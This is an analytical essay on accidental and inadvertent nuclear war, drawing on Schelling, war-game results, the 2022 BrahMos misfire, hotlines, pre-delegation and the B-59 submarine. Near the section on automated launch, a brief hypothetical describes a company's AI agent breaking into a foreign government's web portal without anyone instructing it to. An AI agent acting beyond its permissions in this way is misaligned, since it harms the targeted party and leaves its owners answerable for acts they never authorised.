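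The threat of retaliation matters less as a leader becomes more certain that an attack is real. If he is completely certain, A no longer affects his choice, and he launches whenever C is lower than B. Survivable forces still help, because a leader who can retaliate just as well later gains little by launching now.

Schelling also questioned whether a threat of instant, all-out retaliation was the best way to prevent an accidental war. An enemy who expects a careful response to an ambiguous event has less reason to panic. But careful retaliation may make war look less terrible and so weaken deterrence against a deliberate attack.

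He foresaw trouble even after both sides had recognised that an accident had occurred. If both had gone on high alert, the first to stand down would expose itself to attack. Staying on alert would bring more accidents and false alarms, and each side would be more inclined to see them as significant. He wanted governments to plan in advance how they would stand down together.

Leaders may not follow the formula. It treats the decision as now or never, although waiting usually brings better information. It also leaves out leaders' panic and their horror at using nuclear weapons. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott agree that leaders still have a choice after an accident, but argue that emotion makes that choice harder to predict than a comparison of costs and benefits would suggest.

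### Accident-prone forces and accidental-war-prone forces

An accident-prone force has many accidents. In an accidental-war-prone force, an accident is likely to lead to war. Schelling thought people confused the two. The risk of accidental war depends on both:

accidental wars per year = accidents per year × chance that an accident leads to war

His example was the American bombers' airborne alert. He assumed for the sake of argument that it caused more accidents than keeping the bombers on the ground. But with some bombers already in the air, American leaders could more safely wait if a warning was ambiguous. Soviet leaders would know this and have less reason to fear that the Americans would strike in a panic. If the alert tripled the number of accidents but cut the chance of war from each to a tenth, the risk of accidental war would fall by 70%.

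Schelling's article first appeared in September 1960, and the Goldsboro crash happened four months later. That crash and the one near Thule in 1968 showed that airborne alert was accident-prone. Neither led to war, which fits his argument, though two cases are weak evidence. Thule also exposed a difficulty with the distinction, because the same patrol could cause an accident and make it more likely to lead to war. The bomber was watching a warning station, and a nuclear explosion beside the station could have looked like the start of an attack.

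His comparison also leaves out the harm an accident can do without starting a war, such as the four-megaton explosion that could have happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina. A state that can put enough of its weapons on submarines can avoid this trade-off.

For similar reasons, Schelling thought that protecting weapons did more to prevent accidental war than improving warning systems. Either can help a state retaliate after a surprise attack, but only protected weapons let its leader wait to find out whether a warning is real. Schelling also doubted that fewer weapons always reduce the danger. A small, vulnerable force can make both sides nervous, and a state that saves money on its forces may also spend less on communications and safeguards.

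A 1962 article in New Left Review objected that deterrence increased the opportunities for accidents. If a state has to build more weapons, scatter them and keep them ready at all times, it cannot fit them with safety mechanisms that disable each one until it is needed. The article blamed human judgment more than defective weapons. The objection is a good one against large forces on constant alert, but it is weaker against Schelling's main recommendation, because a force that can survive an attack does not have to be ready to fire within minutes.

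Vulnerable command systems are a more serious problem for Schelling's argument, because hidden submarines do little to reassure a president who expects to be killed or cut off before he can order them to fire. Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, concluded that the American and Soviet command systems were highly vulnerable and prone to delegate launch authority.

### War games with vulnerable command systems

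If the formula is right, a vulnerable command system should tempt leaders to strike early, while they still can. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in conflict with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first.

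The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in one group had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in another had an "exploit", a similar weapon to use against the neighbour. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
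|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | None |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit used them, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on nuclear alert. Among players on teams with only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed that the vulnerability had led to greater nuclear restraint.

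The effect of the exploit fits the formula. A team that expects to disable its neighbour's missiles expects less retaliation, so A falls and striking first becomes more attractive. The vulnerability should raise B and have the same effect, so the result seems to contradict the formula. However, players also said they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. A government that may be unable to launch cannot count on a successful first strike either, so the vulnerability may have raised A as well. The game therefore provides evidence against the idea that a vulnerable command system leads to early nuclear use, but it does not test what happens when the weapons themselves are vulnerable.

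The players also trusted the exploit more than they had reason to. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, with the same uncertainties. Yet in the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. About 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many teams combined the cyber attack with other strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

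Some vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by delegating launch authority to lower-level commanders or automating the launch. One team with both a vulnerability and an exploit ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded, even if no nuclear attack had taken place, and planned to inform the neighbour of this order. Such orders reduce the pressure to strike early but increase the risk of a launch that the leaders do not want.

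Only 9% of the teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the difference between 21% and 11% may be due to chance. The teams wrote plans without an opponent to respond to them, and no lives were at stake. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapons more effective than they thought likely in reality. The game contained no accident or false alarm, so it provides evidence about the incentive to strike early in a crisis, but only indirect evidence about accidental war.

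### Where there is no decision to deter

Schelling's argument is about whether an accident leads to war, and it requires someone to weigh the consequences before going to war. A technical fault involves no such decision, so no threat can stop a short circuit from setting off a warhead. If the warhead explodes near a city, people die whether or not a war follows. Deterrence can affect only what governments do next, which is why Schelling wanted them to be able to reassure each other after an accident. Fear of retaliation may encourage a government to make its weapons safer, but the government already has a strong reason to do so, because an accident is likely to happen on its own territory.

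A rogue officer does make a decision, but he may not care about the costs that deter his government. Schelling admired *Red Alert*, a novel by Peter Bryant in which an American general tries to commit his country to all-out war with the Soviet Union. The general believes that war is inevitable and that the United States will fight it at a disadvantage unless it attacks first. The threat of Soviet retaliation helps his plan. Once he has launched an attack, his government must expect retaliation, so q rises towards 100% and, by the formula, joining the attack becomes the better choice. Locks and the two-person rule protect against such a man better than deterrence does. The two governments may still avoid a full-scale war, and in the novel they bargain at the last minute.

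A rival's threats may influence the officials who decide whether to build an automated launch system and what should trigger it. But once they have switched it on, fear of retaliation cannot prevent a launch, because no person makes the decision at that point. Schelling remarked that a human leader might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as quickly as a computer. If the system launched on a false input, only the country under attack would still have a decision to make, and it would be facing real missiles.

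### Whether any war has been accidental

Some writers think the danger is exaggerated because wars do not start by accident. The historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the 17th to the 20th century and had difficulty finding an accidental one. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply his conclusion to China. In 1999 an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. People died in both incidents, but there was no serious possibility of war. Pottinger and Turpin argue that a mishap can give a government a pretext for war, but that leaders start wars because they expect to gain from them.

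In the think tank CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg makes the weaker claim that truly inadvertent wars are rare. He points to the restraint of American leaders in 1962, when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba, and to Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024, which did not start a full-scale war.

The First World War is the most disputed case. In one common account, each power's war plans required it to mobilise quickly, one mobilisation led to another, and governments lost control. This account strongly influenced Schelling and other Cold War strategists. The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejected it. He argued, as Hymans and colleagues explain, that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of stressful negotiations. Trachtenberg called this an "abdication of control" rather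 than a loss of it.

According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, most historians now see the First World War as the result of a deliberate political process, but political scientists have not agreed on how to classify it. *Is War Rational?* (Lindley, 2001) compares three of their explanations. Stephen Van Evera blamed a mistaken belief that attacking would be easy. Scott Sagan thought the offensive plans were rational responses to political goals and alliances. Jack Levy argued that some governments saw advantages in a limited war but none wanted or expected a world war.

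The dispute is partly about what "accidental" means. If an accidental war is one that nobody decided to fight, there may never have been one, which would not have surprised Schelling. Van Evera's *The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763* defines an inadvertent war more broadly, as one caused by actions that the actors did not expect or want to cause war. A series of deliberate decisions can lead to such a war. A president who launches weapons in response to a false alarm also makes a deliberate decision, so it is not very reassuring that past leaders chose their wars.

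Blainey's work also includes a different kind of exception. In September 1931 the Japanese army seized the Chinese city of Mukden, and then the rest of Manchuria, without authorisation from the government in Tokyo. Blainey did not consider this an accidental war, and he was right that the army acted on purpose, but the case shows that a state can end up at war without its government having decided to fight.

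The historical record also offers little evidence about decisions that leaders must make within minutes. Governments in 1914 had weeks to negotiate, and Kennedy had days to consider his response in 1962. No leader in either crisis had to respond to a warning that nuclear missiles were about to land. The record is also small, with Lindley citing a count of 58 wars between states. Even if none of them was accidental, the true share of accidental wars could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

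In *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait*, Wuthnow (2025) warns that a miscalculation could lead to war even if China avoids a "war of choice" over Taiwan.

Whether wars are deliberate affects how governments should try to prevent them. Lindley argues that deliberate wars are relatively easy to deter, while preventing miscalculation may require changes in how bureaucracies work and how people think. Pottinger and Turpin want Western leaders to worry less about mishaps and more about anything that makes Xi Jinping confident of a quick victory. The war games give them some support, because the teams that used nuclear weapons were those that had an advantage and trusted it. A government can undermine its rival's confidence by building forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, which gives the rival less reason to strike first. Building weapons that could destroy the rival's nuclear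 forces may also discourage a planned attack, but it may make the rival more likely to strike in a panic after an accident.

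## Telling an accident from an attack, and identifying who launched

A leader whose forces can survive an attack has time to find out what happened before he responds. After a nuclear explosion on his territory, or while a missile is heading towards it, he needs to know who launched the weapon, whether their government authorised the launch, and whether more weapons will follow. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A missile may have come from a Russian silo without the Russian government having ordered the launch, and a government that did order an attack may have planned to fire only one missile.

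In the first hour, the most important question is whether more weapons are coming, because that determines how dangerous it is to wait. Investigators can assign blame months later. Early on, knowing whether the government authorised the launch is useful mainly for judging what might follow, since an officer acting alone can fire only the weapons he controls, while a government that has decided on war can fire its whole arsenal.

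### What sensors, debris and intelligence can show

| Evidence | When it becomes available | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Within minutes of launch | Where missiles took off, and how many | Who gave the order |
| Radar tracks | Within minutes | Course, speed and likely target | Who gave the order, and what the missile carries |
| Intelligence on the other side's forces and messages | Minutes to weeks | Whether other forces are preparing to attack | Plans that the other side has hidden |
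| Wreckage | Hours to days after impact | Type of missile, and whether it had a live warhead | Why it flew |
| Nuclear forensics | Days to weeks after an explosion | Type of weapon, and the likely source of its material | Who exploded it |

A launch from a known silo field identifies the country almost at once, but a launch from the open ocean is harder to attribute because several states have missile submarines and the submarine that fired stays hidden. Radar may detect a low-flying cruise missile late or not at all, and a bomb that arrives by ship has no flight path to trace.

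Nuclear forensics is the analysis of radioactive material to find out where it came from. After an explosion, laboratories measure the isotopes in the debris, work out what kind of weapon could have produced them, and compare the results with what they know about each state's production. Even a perfect match would identify only the state that made the bomb, which would not be the attacker if thieves had stolen it. The results would come far too late for a president considering launch on warning, but they could help a government that had chosen to wait.

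None of these methods directly shows whether a launch was authorised, because a missile fired by a rogue crew flies just like one that a president ordered. The victim has to judge from the circumstances. A government starting a nuclear war would usually fire many missiles and ready the rest of its forces, so a single missile from a country whose bombers are still parked suggests an accident. It does not prove one, since a government planning a surprise attack would avoid visible preparations.

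### When a government says it was an accident

The missile's owner may tell the victim that the launch was an accident. If victims always believed such claims, an attacker could destroy something valuable with one missile and then claim it was an accident. But a real accident could lead to war if victims never believed them.

Bayes' rule shows how much a claim should change the victim's mind:

odds of an accident after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence after an accident ÷ chance of the evidence after an attack)

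Suppose the victim initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Evidence that is 20 times as likely after an accident as after an attack raises the probability of an accident to about 95%, or odds of 20 to 1. A denial alone barely changes the probability. If 99% of governments that had an accident would deny attacking, and 90% of attackers would too, a denial is only 1.1 times as likely after an accident and raises the probability from 50% to 52%.

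| What the victim learns | Chance of an accident, starting from 50% | Chance of an accident, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 52% | 11% |
| Evidence 20 times likelier after an accident | 95% | 69% |
| Two independent pieces of such evidence | 99.8% | 98% |

The right-hand column could represent a crisis, when the victim already expects an attack. Evidence that would be convincing proof of an accident in calm times then leaves a 31% chance that the attack was deliberate. Two pieces of evidence deserve full weight only if they are independent. A government that falsely claims an accident can both forge the maintenance log and coach the witnesses, so the log and the testimony may not be independent.

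To be convincing, a claim has to come with something that an honest government can afford and an attacker cannot. Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to either. Grounding its bombers might cost an honest government 10, because it is briefly weaker, and cost an attacker 70, because he gives up his second wave. Only the honest government would ground them. Several actions could have this effect:

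- The owner can give the victim the missile's course and aim point while it is still in flight, which helps the victim clear the area or shoot the missile down. American forces are supposed to have these facts ready. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents* lists aim point, direction, speed and time on target among the details of a NUCFLASH report, and tells officers not to delay the report if some are missing.
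- It can stand down its remaining forces where the victim's satellites can see them.
- It can let foreign observers check that nobody is preparing another launch. Schelling wanted such people available in advance, so that they could look at whatever the host invited them to see and report home.
- It can open the wreckage, the records and the launch crew to a joint inquiry.

Compensation is weaker evidence of an accident, because an attacker might gladly pay for a building if it had destroyed a command post. Punishing a few officers is also weak evidence, because a government loses little by doing so.

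An honest government may still hesitate to stand down its forces or refuse to open its bases to observers. Standing down is frightening while the victim is deciding whether to retaliate, and Schelling warned that observers could help an enemy target weapons or learn when they were out of action.

The danger of an attacker falsely claiming an accident is limited because the claim is believable only for a small attack, not for one involving 500 missiles. After a single explosion, a victim with submarines at sea can usually wait before responding, since one missile cannot destroy all the submarines. The main exception is a strike on the capital or the command system, which could leave nobody able to order a response later. An attacker also cannot use the excuse often, because each new "accident" would be harder to believe.

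The victim can hold back from retaliating while it investigates the claim that the launch was an accident, and it can demand the same compensation and safeguards whether or not it believes the claim. This leaves less to gain from lying and avoids turning an accident into a war.

### India's BrahMos launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024), this was the first time a cruise missile belonging to one nuclear-armed state had landed in another.

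Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 6:43 p.m., while it was still over India, according to a military briefing reported by Dawn (2022). The missile turned suddenly towards Pakistan, crossed the border at an altitude that airliners use, and flew 124 kilometres into the country in under four minutes. It came down near the city of Mian Channu at 6:50, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan said it had tracked the whole flight from near the Indian town of Sirsa, while Indian sources said the missile was launched from Ambala.

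Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Indian officers never used the hotline between the two armies' top commanders. Air force officials instead shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches. Pakistan most needed to know about this shutdown, and India could have told it in one phone call.

The next evening a Pakistani military spokesman announced the incident, said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain it. India took 48 hours to confirm the misfire (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The Indian defence ministry then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered an inquiry.

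In August 2022 the Indian air force said an inquiry had found that three officers caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reported. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, quotes an air force court filing that faults the commander of a road convoy for not making sure that the "combat connectors" of every missile on a mobile launcher were disconnected before it moved. The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* asked why the first statement had mentioned a technical malfunction if people had broken the rules. Both explanations may be true, since a careless crew can leave a missile exposed to an electrical fault.

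Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. No official confirmed this in the report. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan showed restraint because the two armies had been keeping a ceasefire since February 2021, Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one, and Pakistani officials were convinced that the missile was unarmed.

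The evidence also favoured an accident before India said anything. There was only one missile, it hit nothing of military value and no explosion followed. But Pakistan could learn most of this only after the missile had landed. Christopher Clary, a South Asia specialist quoted by Bloomberg, thought Pakistan would have had a few minutes at most, and perhaps only seconds, to coordinate a response during the flight.

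India's silence after the BrahMos launch could have made matters worse. Suppose that an accident and an attack seem equally likely at first, that 80% of governments that had an accident would say so within an hour, and that 60% of attackers would claim to have had one. Silence is then twice as likely after an attack, and it lowers the chance of an accident from one half to one third. The BrahMos case suggests that silence should count for less than this, because embarrassed officials may stay quiet for two days after a real accident. Knowing this gives the next victim some help in interpreting silence, but it doesn't justify a delay in calling.

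An accident explains the BrahMos launch better than a deliberate test does, although some Pakistanis never accepted India's account. Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in September 2022 that "the launch was no accident". The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* argues that India wanted to measure Pakistan's reaction. A test of Pakistan's defences might also have used a single unarmed missile, so the flight alone doesn't rule one out. However, India dismissed three officers after the launch, and one of them challenged his dismissal in court, where he would have had every reason to reveal an order to fire. In the same case, the government's own lawyer said that the launch had embarrassed India and could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike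 Situation*.

Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports that Pakistan rejected India's "purported closure" of the matter and asked for a joint investigation. A joint investigation could have made India's account more convincing, but India investigated alone, so Pakistan had to take its findings on trust.

The same launch would have been far more dangerous in wartime. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and an aide quoted in Herald Goa's *Moment of Crisis* said that Pakistan had reacted within seconds to a BrahMos launch. A missile launched by accident that week would have looked the same as those fired deliberately.

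### Catalytic war

A state that misidentifies its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country, and a third party might try to cause this. Schelling found an example in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, which depicts a final war that no one need have planned. Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States, deciding within minutes, retaliates against Russia.

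A third party could explode a weapon of uncertain origin, seize and fire another state's weapon, feed false data into a warning system, or deceive leaders about what their rival is doing. A small group could hardly imitate a large attack with real weapons, and a victim that sees one explosion and no missiles has reason to suspect someone other than a superpower. False data can imitate an attack of any size, but the deceiver has to fool every independent sensor or insert the false data where the sensors' data are combined.

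Deceiving leaders may be easier. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), experts describe campaigns that combine cyberattacks on sensors, manipulated media and false reports to distort what an American president believes. Such a campaign could aim to provoke a mistaken retaliation, or to make the president doubt that a real attack is happening or that his own forces would obey. One expert mentioned AI-made audio or video of people the president trusts, sent over insecure channels.

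Shaw and colleagues draw these possibilities from interviews with 32 specialists, and do not present them as a consensus or estimate their likelihood. A forged video could make a later, ordinary false alarm more believable by raising a leader's estimate of the chance of attack, though it would not itself put missiles on a radar screen. Leaders who know that a convincing video call is easy to fake may also dismiss a genuine one in which their rival admits to an accident.

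Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that the May 2025 fighting in South Asia produced an unprecedented amount of false information, enough to obscure what had happened even weeks later. The fighting did not lead to nuclear use, and the false reports could have arisen without a third party seeking a larger war.

### Hotlines, the 1971 agreement and launch notices

A victim can check a suspicious message more easily if both governments already have a channel they trust. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what to send through theirs in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), often known as the accidents agreement. It commits each side to:

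- maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use
- notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and try to disarm or destroy the weapon if it is its own
- notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if someone interferes with them, and this could lead to war
- give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other
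- use the hotline between the two governments for urgent messages.

The duty to report unidentified objects is unusual because it falls on the possible victim. A government that sees something strange on its radar is supposed to tell its rival, which may be able to explain it. But the agreement does not require either side to prove what it says, so a government can claim an accident without evidence. It can also use the hotline to send flight data or offer to stand down.

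In 1987 the two countries also set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange written messages around the clock. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, explain that US senators had wanted the centres to help manage crises, but the final agreement mostly limited them to sending notices required by treaties. Under a 1988 agreement, reproduced in Russian Life (2009), the centres also send notices of ballistic missile launches.

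Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two incidents to show what the centres can do. On 11 September 2001 American forces went on high alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used its centre to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry of its research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have arrived if it had gone through the Russian centre, which is part of the defence ministry.

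That is plausible, but the 1995 case may show less than they suggest. They accept the popular account of Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase, which Podvig doubts. They also concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation. The 2001 message was credible partly because everyone could see why the Americans were on alert.

The 1971 agreement has no expiry date. In October 2023 the American and Russian centres were still testing their line every two hours, although most other contact had dwindled after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, had been a major source of their routine traffic, producing more than 25,000 notifications, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. A separate 1988 agreement covers launch notices.

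India and Pakistan have several hotlines and a 2005 agreement to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and as of March 2024 the two countries had not agreed to a similar rule for them in response to the 2022 BrahMos incident. The Stimson Center explains that India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear and did not want to appear to accept Pakistan's criticism. Such a rule would have had little effect in 2022 anyway, because the launch was accidental. A requirement to report accidental launches immediately would have been more useful.

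A hotline might not help while a missile is in flight. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts a BrahMos's flight time to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes, which is too short for a hotline call. Slower Pakistani cruise missiles take ten to fifteen minutes to reach India, which might leave enough time. For fast missiles, a hotline is mainly useful after impact, when the country that was hit is deciding whether to retaliate. The military hotline between India and Pakistan, along with American diplomacy, helped end the fighting in May 2025.

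### Whether "the machine did it" excuses a state

A government whose automated system launched a missile might say that no human wanted the attack. If true, this matters a great deal to the victim, because it means the other government has not chosen war. But that government is still responsible for the launch, because it built the system, connected it to weapons and switched it on.

The 1971 agreement supports this view because it obliges each side to guard against accidental and unauthorised use of the weapons "under its control". A state that let software fire a missile by mistake would have failed in that duty, whatever its leaders intended. International law also generally treats the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. It would be strange to excuse a government more readily for its software than for a disobedient officer, particularly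 if that government had promised to keep people responsible for nuclear decisions.

Accepting the excuse would also give governments a reason to automate their weapons, because they could then deny responsibility for them. A government might also blame a hacker. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear-armed drones or other uncrewed platforms could be hacked or escape their owner's control. An outsider would find it hard to tell a hacked drone from one that its owner had sent and then denied sending.

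Suppose a company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a foreign government's web portal although nobody at the company had told it to. As with an automated launch, the question would be how far an owner must answer for something its machine did without permission. The comparison is limited because a company is not a state, an intrusion into a portal is not an armed attack, and the foreign government would not have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

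Automation also makes it harder to tell whether more weapons will follow. A government can arrest a rogue officer without making other officers more likely to fire. But if one launcher fires because of a software fault, every launcher with the same software may fire when it receives similar inputs. The missile's owner may not understand the fault well enough to promise that it will not recur. The owner would then have to disconnect the remaining launchers and let the victim verify this, which would leave the owner less able to defend itself.

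## Launch authority given in advance to officers or machines

Some governments have authorised nuclear use in advance, so that their forces could retaliate even if nobody was left to give the order. Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority to use the weapons under stated conditions. A government could also give that authority to a machine, which would then launch without any further human decision.

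The argument for either arrangement runs as follows:

1. A first strike might kill the leaders who can order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces.
2. An enemy who expected to escape retaliation in this way might be tempted to attack.
3. Retaliation must therefore be certain even if the leaders are gone.
4. So the authority to launch must pass to someone or something that survives.

Even O'Brien (2019), who opposes automated launch in *Whither Skynet?*, accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are hard to detect and could threaten Washington, though he thinks this has been true for decades. But killing the president would not be enough to prevent retaliation, because the president has successors and the United States has airborne command posts. An attacker would have to kill or isolate many people at nearly the same time.

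Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. If an attacker would gain G by destroying its rival's government, would lose L if the rival retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at p, the attack is worthwhile only if:

G > p × L

If an attacker would lose 50 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, any chance of retaliation above 2% is enough to deter it. But deterrence can fail if the attacker underestimates that chance. In the war games run by Schneider and colleagues, players trusted a weapon for use against the enemy's command system more than its description justified.

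O'Brien suggests keeping political leaders in command with mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggests a "letter of last resort", a British practice in which submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government no longer exists. A letter that tells the captain to retaliate, or lets him decide, is itself a form of pre-delegation. However, the captain of a hidden submarine can spend days finding out whether anyone at home is still in charge.

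### American pre-delegation

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided the first documentary proof that American presidents had delegated nuclear authority. Burr (2001) traces the policy to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence over American territory. Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions for commanders in late 1959. An earlier draft of the authorisation, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited commanders to the weapons they needed against military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

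The commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. They could use it only after a major attack, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a large assault on major American forces abroad, and only if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. The authority lapsed once they could reach him or his successor.

These conditions were looser than they may appear. An attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional Soviet attack had overwhelmed his troops. Commanders could also lose contact with Washington in peacetime. Links to the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii reportedly failed for part of every day, and Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, delegated his authority to the next level of command under similar conditions.

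According to Burr, Eisenhower said in 1958 that delegating launch authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened the draft instructions so that nobody could assume that authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read them. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would find out and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. But secrecy made the policy less useful as a deterrent, because Soviet leaders could only guess that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

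The orders to individual commanders remain heavily censored. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applies when a nuclear attack on the United States is confirmed and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructs the commander to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces, such as bombers, that they may be recalled before they reach the target area, a safeguard that does not work for missiles.

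Presidents Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept Eisenhower's instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Presidents up to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). In 1998 unnamed sources told the newspaper that some elements of pre-delegation still existed, and the White House declined to comment.

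### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October American ships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface.

Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal three days earlier. Soviet captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), but Peace News, drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that the description reached B-59 before the submarine dived on 25 October. Even if the crew knew about the signal, they would have found it hard to tell practice charges from real ones.

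Accounts differ on what Captain Valentin Savitsky did next. Secular Solstice's *Vadim Orlov on How Close We Came to Nuclear War* reproduces the account of Orlov, who led the radio intercept group on board. In his account, while the submarine was underwater, Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

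Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that American aircraft flew low over B-59 while it was on the surface that night, with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

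Both accounts may be true, and Peace News describes one order underwater and another on the surface. But Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov saw it but avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo in his only known public statement. Sources disagree about whether he commanded the four submarines or was the brigade's chief of staff.

Savitsky's authority is also disputed. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, and that a captain at war was certainly authorised to use his weapons. In the usual account, a captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this account but warns that the details are controversial. Alexander Mozgovoi, the journalist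 who published Orlov's account, said that Savitsky had considered "unauthorized use", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*.

A launch from B-59 would have been unauthorised if captains could fire only after the enemy had holed the hull, because there is no report in the accounts that B-59 was holed. It would have been closer to a mistaken launch if a captain could use his weapons whenever he believed the country was at war.

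Pre-delegation is meant for times when officers cannot reach their superiors, but those are also the times when they know least about what is happening. The last news the Soviet submarine B-59 received before it dived suggested that war was about to begin. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concludes that conditions like these may have led Soviet commanders, more than once, to contemplate using nuclear weapons. The Americans did not know that the captain they were threatening might be able to respond with a nuclear weapon.

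### The cost of more holders

Every additional person with launch authority could misuse it. Suppose 100 officers can each launch alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly. If they act independently, the chance of at least one wrongful launch in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

| Officers who can launch alone | Chance of a wrongful launch in one year | Chance in 50 years |
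|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. To keep the total risk from 100 officers to one in a million per year, each officer's annual risk would have to be about one in 100 million. No screening programme could show that an officer was that reliable.

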